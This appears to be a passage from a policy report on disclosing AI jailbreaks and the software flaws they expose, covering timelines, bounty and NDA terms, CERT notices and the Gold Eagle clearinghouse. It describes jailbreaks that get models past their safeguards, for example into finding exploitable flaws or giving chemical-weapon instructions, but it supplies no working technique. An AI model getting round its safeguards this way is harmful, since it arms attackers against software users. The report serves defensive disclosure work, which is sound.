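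Small companies, volunteer maintainers and independent researchers are the most likely to miss out, because they often have no security department to apply for them. A company already under attack may not have time to apply. Vetting also gives two AI companies a large say in which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

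OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to reach defenders who have less money. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support, with priority for groups such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Credits pay for using a model, but many maintainers have too few people to check its findings.

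As of November 2026, Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer security requests than Fable 5 did, but it still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply through the Cyber Verification Program to use advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security.

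A team approved only for Opus 5.5 may not be far behind one with Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3% and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, though either model may have recalled some of them from training. Moussouris's prediction that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos looks less certain now that they can apply. A volunteer who maintains a project alone may still be limited to Fable.

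## What a red-team report itself gives away

When a red team gets past a model's safeguards, its report may contain two things that an attacker would want: the technique that worked, and any unpatched flaw that the model revealed. The model's developer can block the technique, but only the software's maintainers can patch the flaw. One part may be safe to publish months before the other.

The only sensitive information in Amazon's report on Fable 5 was probably a technique. According to Moussouris, the vulnerabilities it described were either already public or planted in code written for the test, so no maintainer needed time to fix them.

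### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies and researchers usually handle unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, keeps quiet for an agreed period called an embargo, and publishes once a fix is out or the embargo ends. Without a deadline, the company would have little reason to hurry.

If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can notify all of them and arrange a common disclosure date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the CERT Coordination Center has done this since 1988. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and finders could still share the information privately with others who were affected.

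### One report, two routes

Suppose an independent researcher finds a technique that gets a company's model to look for security flaws when it should refuse. She gives the model the code of an open-source library that reads image files. The model finds an unreported flaw and writes a proof of concept. She then finds that the technique also works on a second company's model.

She should write two reports, each leaving out what its readers don't need.

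| | The technique | The unpatched flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | Both model developers | The library's maintainers |
| What she sends them | The full technique and the model versions | The flaw's location, affected versions and proof of concept |
| What she leaves out | The library's name and the flaw's details | How she got past the safeguards |
| The fix | A new classifier or more training | A patch that users have to install |
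| When she publishes | After both developers have blocked it, and only in outline | After users have had time to install the patch |

She writes to the maintainers and the first developer on day 0, and to the second developer on day 3. She demonstrates the technique on a flaw she planted in her own code, so the developers can reproduce the technique without seeing the real flaw. She tells the maintainers that a publicly available model found their flaw, because other people could find it the same way.

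The first developer blocks the technique on day 10 and the second on day 30. The maintainers release a patch on day 45. If she published her full transcript on day 10, she would expose the second developer's model for 20 days and the library's users for at least 35. She can instead publish an outline of the technique on day 30, as long as it doesn't identify the library. She can then publish details of the flaw on day 75, a month after the patch. If the maintainers miss the agreed deadline, she can warn users to turn off the affected feature while keeping the proof of concept private.

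Leaving the flaw out of the developers' report makes the jailbreak harder to rate. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software can by itself raise a jailbreak's severity, but the developers can't confirm that the model found such a flaw until they know what it is. The software's maintainers could confirm that the flaw is serious without describing it, or the developers could revise their rating after the patch comes out.

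The first developer may also have the conversation in its own records. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, so its staff could read about the flaw there. The researcher should warn the developer that the transcript describes an unpatched flaw, so the developer can limit who sees it.

If the first developer is Anthropic, US officials may also learn about the technique, because Anthropic promised in June to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

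### Where the comparison with software fails

In one respect, a jailbreak is easier to deal with than a software flaw. Most leading models run on servers that the developer or its partners control, so a new classifier can protect everyone at once. Attackers also can't download the old and new classifiers to compare them, as they can with software before and after a patch. Open-weight models have neither advantage, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running the old version.

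A developer can rarely fix a jailbreak completely. A safeguard learns from examples to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and CNAS points out that no model generalises perfectly from its examples. Even if a classifier blocks a technique, a variation may get through, so there is no clear date after which the technique is safe to publish.

Google has cited the difficulty of such fixes as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right, since blocking a known technique can be quick even if protecting a model against everything similar takes years. But the quick fix alone is reason enough to accept reports.

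A technique that works on several companies' models also causes more trouble than a flaw in a shared software library, because each AI company has to change its own safeguards, while the library's maintainers can write one patch for everybody. A company that publishes first may expose the others, and waiting for the slowest can delay publication for all of them.

A skilled reader may be able to rebuild a jailbreak from a partial description. One researcher who developed a universal jailbreak in 2025 considered this risk before publishing test results and a general description of the jailbreak, but not the prompt. Before publishing, the researcher informed the developers who could be reached, and offered AI companies and government institutes a fuller private report on request.

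The researcher's main reasons for publishing were that all the component techniques had already appeared in the research literature and that public attention would encourage developers to improve. But the details might help someone reconstruct the attack, and results for named models would show attackers which ones were weakest. The researcher was very unsure how much detail was safe.

The components were already public, but this only partly justifies listing them, because the working combination was not public and the list leaves an attacker fewer combinations to try. But the limited account let readers see that current models were vulnerable, which a private report could not have done.

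### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

After the Fable dispute, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems, to collect cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

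Anthropic and OpenAI also run paid bounty programmes for jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The terms are much stricter. Researchers must be accepted and sign an NDA. Under Anthropic's terms, they may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs and findings. It is unclear whether a researcher bound by either agreement could warn another company about a jailbreak that works on its model too. On its help pages, Anthropic says it sets rewards at its own discretion using an internal rubric.

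Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure after the shutdown. Another, better reason for the difference is that maintainers can patch a software flaw but not the recipe for a nerve agent, so some information about weapons should stay secret permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but they object to NDAs that also prevent researchers from describing their work in general terms after a fix.

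A developer that requires reporters to sign an NDA may lower the severity score of a jailbreak of its own model, because Anthropic's draft scale gives a technique 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The lower score is fair only if other people would struggle to find the technique independently.

Researchers have fewer ways to report jailbreaks to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no vulnerability disclosure programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. They tried the feedback buttons in Google's product and received no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

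Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may ignore reports partly because a written record could help someone sue them later. They cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars and OpenAI's initial support for a bill limiting AI companies' liability. This evidence shows that companies worry about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason, and understaffing would explain a lack of response equally well.

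They want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They also want NDAs to allow disclosure to governments and other affected companies. These are sensible demands, although both men search for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better terms. Anthropic's cyber programme already meets some of them, which suggests the demands are practical.

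A researcher can also report findings through the CERT Coordination Center, as the finders of the two 2025 jailbreaks did. The centre notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published its notice on April 25, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

The centre wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. However, its entries for individual companies contain a statement only from DeepSeek and don't show who made changes, so customers couldn't tell which services were still vulnerable. The notice also outlines how both jailbreaks work, which could give an attacker the general idea. A short entry for each company with the date of its fix would have been more useful to customers without revealing more of the technique.

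### What outsiders could check without the technique

Keeping a technique secret makes misuse less likely, but it also stops outsiders from testing claims about it. In June 2026, almost nobody outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government had read Amazon's report, so the public had to decide whose account to trust.

An outsider can check some of Anthropic's claims without the technique. To find out whether other models could spot the same flaws, the outsider needs the code that Amazon used and the answers Fable gave. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reportedly answer such requests without a bypass, so the outsider could give them the code and compare their answers with Fable's.

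Publishing this material would do little harm if Moussouris described it correctly. Amazon could leave out the exploit demonstration if it might still work on unpatched machines. Testers would have to plant new flaws for future tests, since later models might learn the published ones from their training data. That seems like little extra work for letting independent experts repeat Anthropic's comparison.

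An outsider would need the technique to check how widely it worked, and would have to explore it much as an attacker would. Publishing only the code and answers would not have settled the dispute, because officials were most worried about what else the technique might unlock.

Some of the technique became public anyway. Moussouris told The Atlantic what the researchers had asked Fable to do, in a report that Willison quotes. She could hardly have argued that the requests were ordinary defensive work without describing them. Her description probably did little damage, because Fable was offline at the time and Anthropic blocked the specific technique before restoring access. If the model had still been available, the interview could have helped people copy the bypass.

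### Review by experts or the government

Independent experts could read a report confidentially and publish their conclusions without revealing the technique. Moussouris's review was close to this, and most of what the public knows about Amazon's test comes from it. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and she was only one reviewer. Several experts chosen by someone outside the dispute would be more convincing, particularly if they answered the same questions separately and published their disagreements.

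Reviewers would also need access to the model. An expert can judge from a transcript whether an answer is correct, but not how the technique performs on harder code. In June, Fable was offline, so Anthropic would have had to give reviewers private access. The public would still have had to trust the reviewers, though the reviewers would have had less at stake than Anthropic or the administration.

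CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks and authorise public disclosure in a way that minimises risk. Reproducing a jailbreak gives much better evidence than reading about it, and these agencies can handle secret material. In June, the public learned CAISI's verdict on Fable's safeguards only from Anthropic. A short report from CAISI, giving the number of attempts and the kinds of task it tried, would have been more informative.

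If the government controls publication, CAISI's officials might be reluctant to publish a finding that their own department's controls on Fable were unnecessary. A fixed deadline would help. The agencies would have to publish at least their conclusions by then unless they gave a specific reason for delay. Some researchers may also hesitate to report an unpatched flaw to the National Security Agency because it breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence.

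Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent organisation that receives jailbreaks, grades them and notifies all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty funded by the companies. A researcher would then need to submit a jailbreak only once, and no company could suppress it.

This is the best proposal for jailbreaks that affect several companies, but it has risks. The organisation would hold working jailbreaks for many leading models, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. If it depended on AI companies for money, it might also hesitate to give their models bad grades. Fixed contributions that a company couldn't withdraw after a bad result would reduce that pressure.

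### Publishing totals instead of techniques

Testers can also publish overall results and keep the individual jailbreaks private. FAR.AI does this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by November 2026. According to the tracker, one jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

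Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed organisation to publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, their severity and how long the developer took to fix them. Fix times would be especially useful, because developers now say little about how quickly they respond. But an average alone can be misleading. Suppose a developer fixes 40 minor jailbreaks in two days each and ten critical ones in 60 days each. Its average is 13.6 days, which hides how slowly it fixes the critical ones.

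Totals let the public compare companies and see whether they improve. They can't settle a dispute over a single jailbreak, so they would have been little help to someone judging Amazon's report in June. Totals also show attackers which models are easiest to break, although attackers can find this out by trying.

### The federal clearinghouse and other new channels

The executive order of June 2, 2026, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, assigned the planned clearinghouse to coordinate work to find and validate software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. This would help with an unpatched flaw in a red-team report, but not with the technique the report gives away.

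The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14. An official said that government and industry engineers would work together to "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic had already promised to take part.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission matters because a collection of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*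 that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

CISA and the Treasury have since launched software for Gold Eagle that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then go to VINCE, CISA's existing system for handling such cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This could save time for maintainers who now receive reports of the same AI-found flaw from several people. The published descriptions of Gold Eagle don't mention jailbreaks.

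The government could extend it to cover them, since the CERT Coordination Center used VINCE for its notice on the 2025 jailbreaks. Researchers from several US universities have also built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026 that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to the centre. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool an early step that depends on AI companies choosing to cooperate. The lack of company statements in the 2025 notice gives some reason to doubt that they will.

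AI companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum can also warn one another about jailbreaks privately, under an information-sharing agreement the Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much members use the agreement.

The researcher in the earlier example could now send the image library's flaw to Gold Eagle. She could try to report the technique through FLARE-AI, but if the companies didn't respond there, she would still have to contact each one herself.
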